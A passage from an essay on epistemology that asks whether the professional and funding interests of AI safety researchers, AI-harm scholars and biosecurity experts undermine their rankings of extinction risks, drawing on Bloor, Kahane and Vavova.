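Scholars who study the present harms of AI compete with AI safety researchers for jobs, readers and government attention, so they stand to gain if people come to see the fear of extinction as a fashion among rich programmers. Bloor observed that scientific controversies generally have opposing interests on each side. When one discipline gives up its claim to a subject, another has usually been advancing its own. Biosecurity experts' careers also depend on people taking pathogens seriously. The heads of AI companies may have commercial reasons either to exaggerate the danger or to deny it.

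None of this refutes any of these people, just as Thiel's gifts don't refute Yudkowsky. But it should affect how much weight we give their claims. If a biosecurity researcher calls pathogens the greatest danger, she is saying what we would expect whether or not it is true. We learn more if she says that AI is worse, just as we would learn more from the invented community disposed towards AI if it ranked something else first. That ranking would lower your estimate for AI from 25% to about 8%, slightly further than the same ranking from the neutral community would.

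If having a profession and a funder were enough to discredit a belief, critics would have to reject the views of almost everyone who studies these dangers. Kahane makes a related objection to philosophers who use evolution to debunk only the moral intuitions they dislike. He argues that their method, if it worked, would undermine far more of our values than they intend.

Vavova's rule avoids this by requiring a reason to think that a particular influence led people into error. The critics would need evidence that software people are worse than biologists, economists or journalists at comparing these dangers, or that the longtermist community rewards the wrong answer. Even that evidence would remove only one reason for putting AI first, and the critics would still need an argument for putting pathogens, or anything else, first instead.
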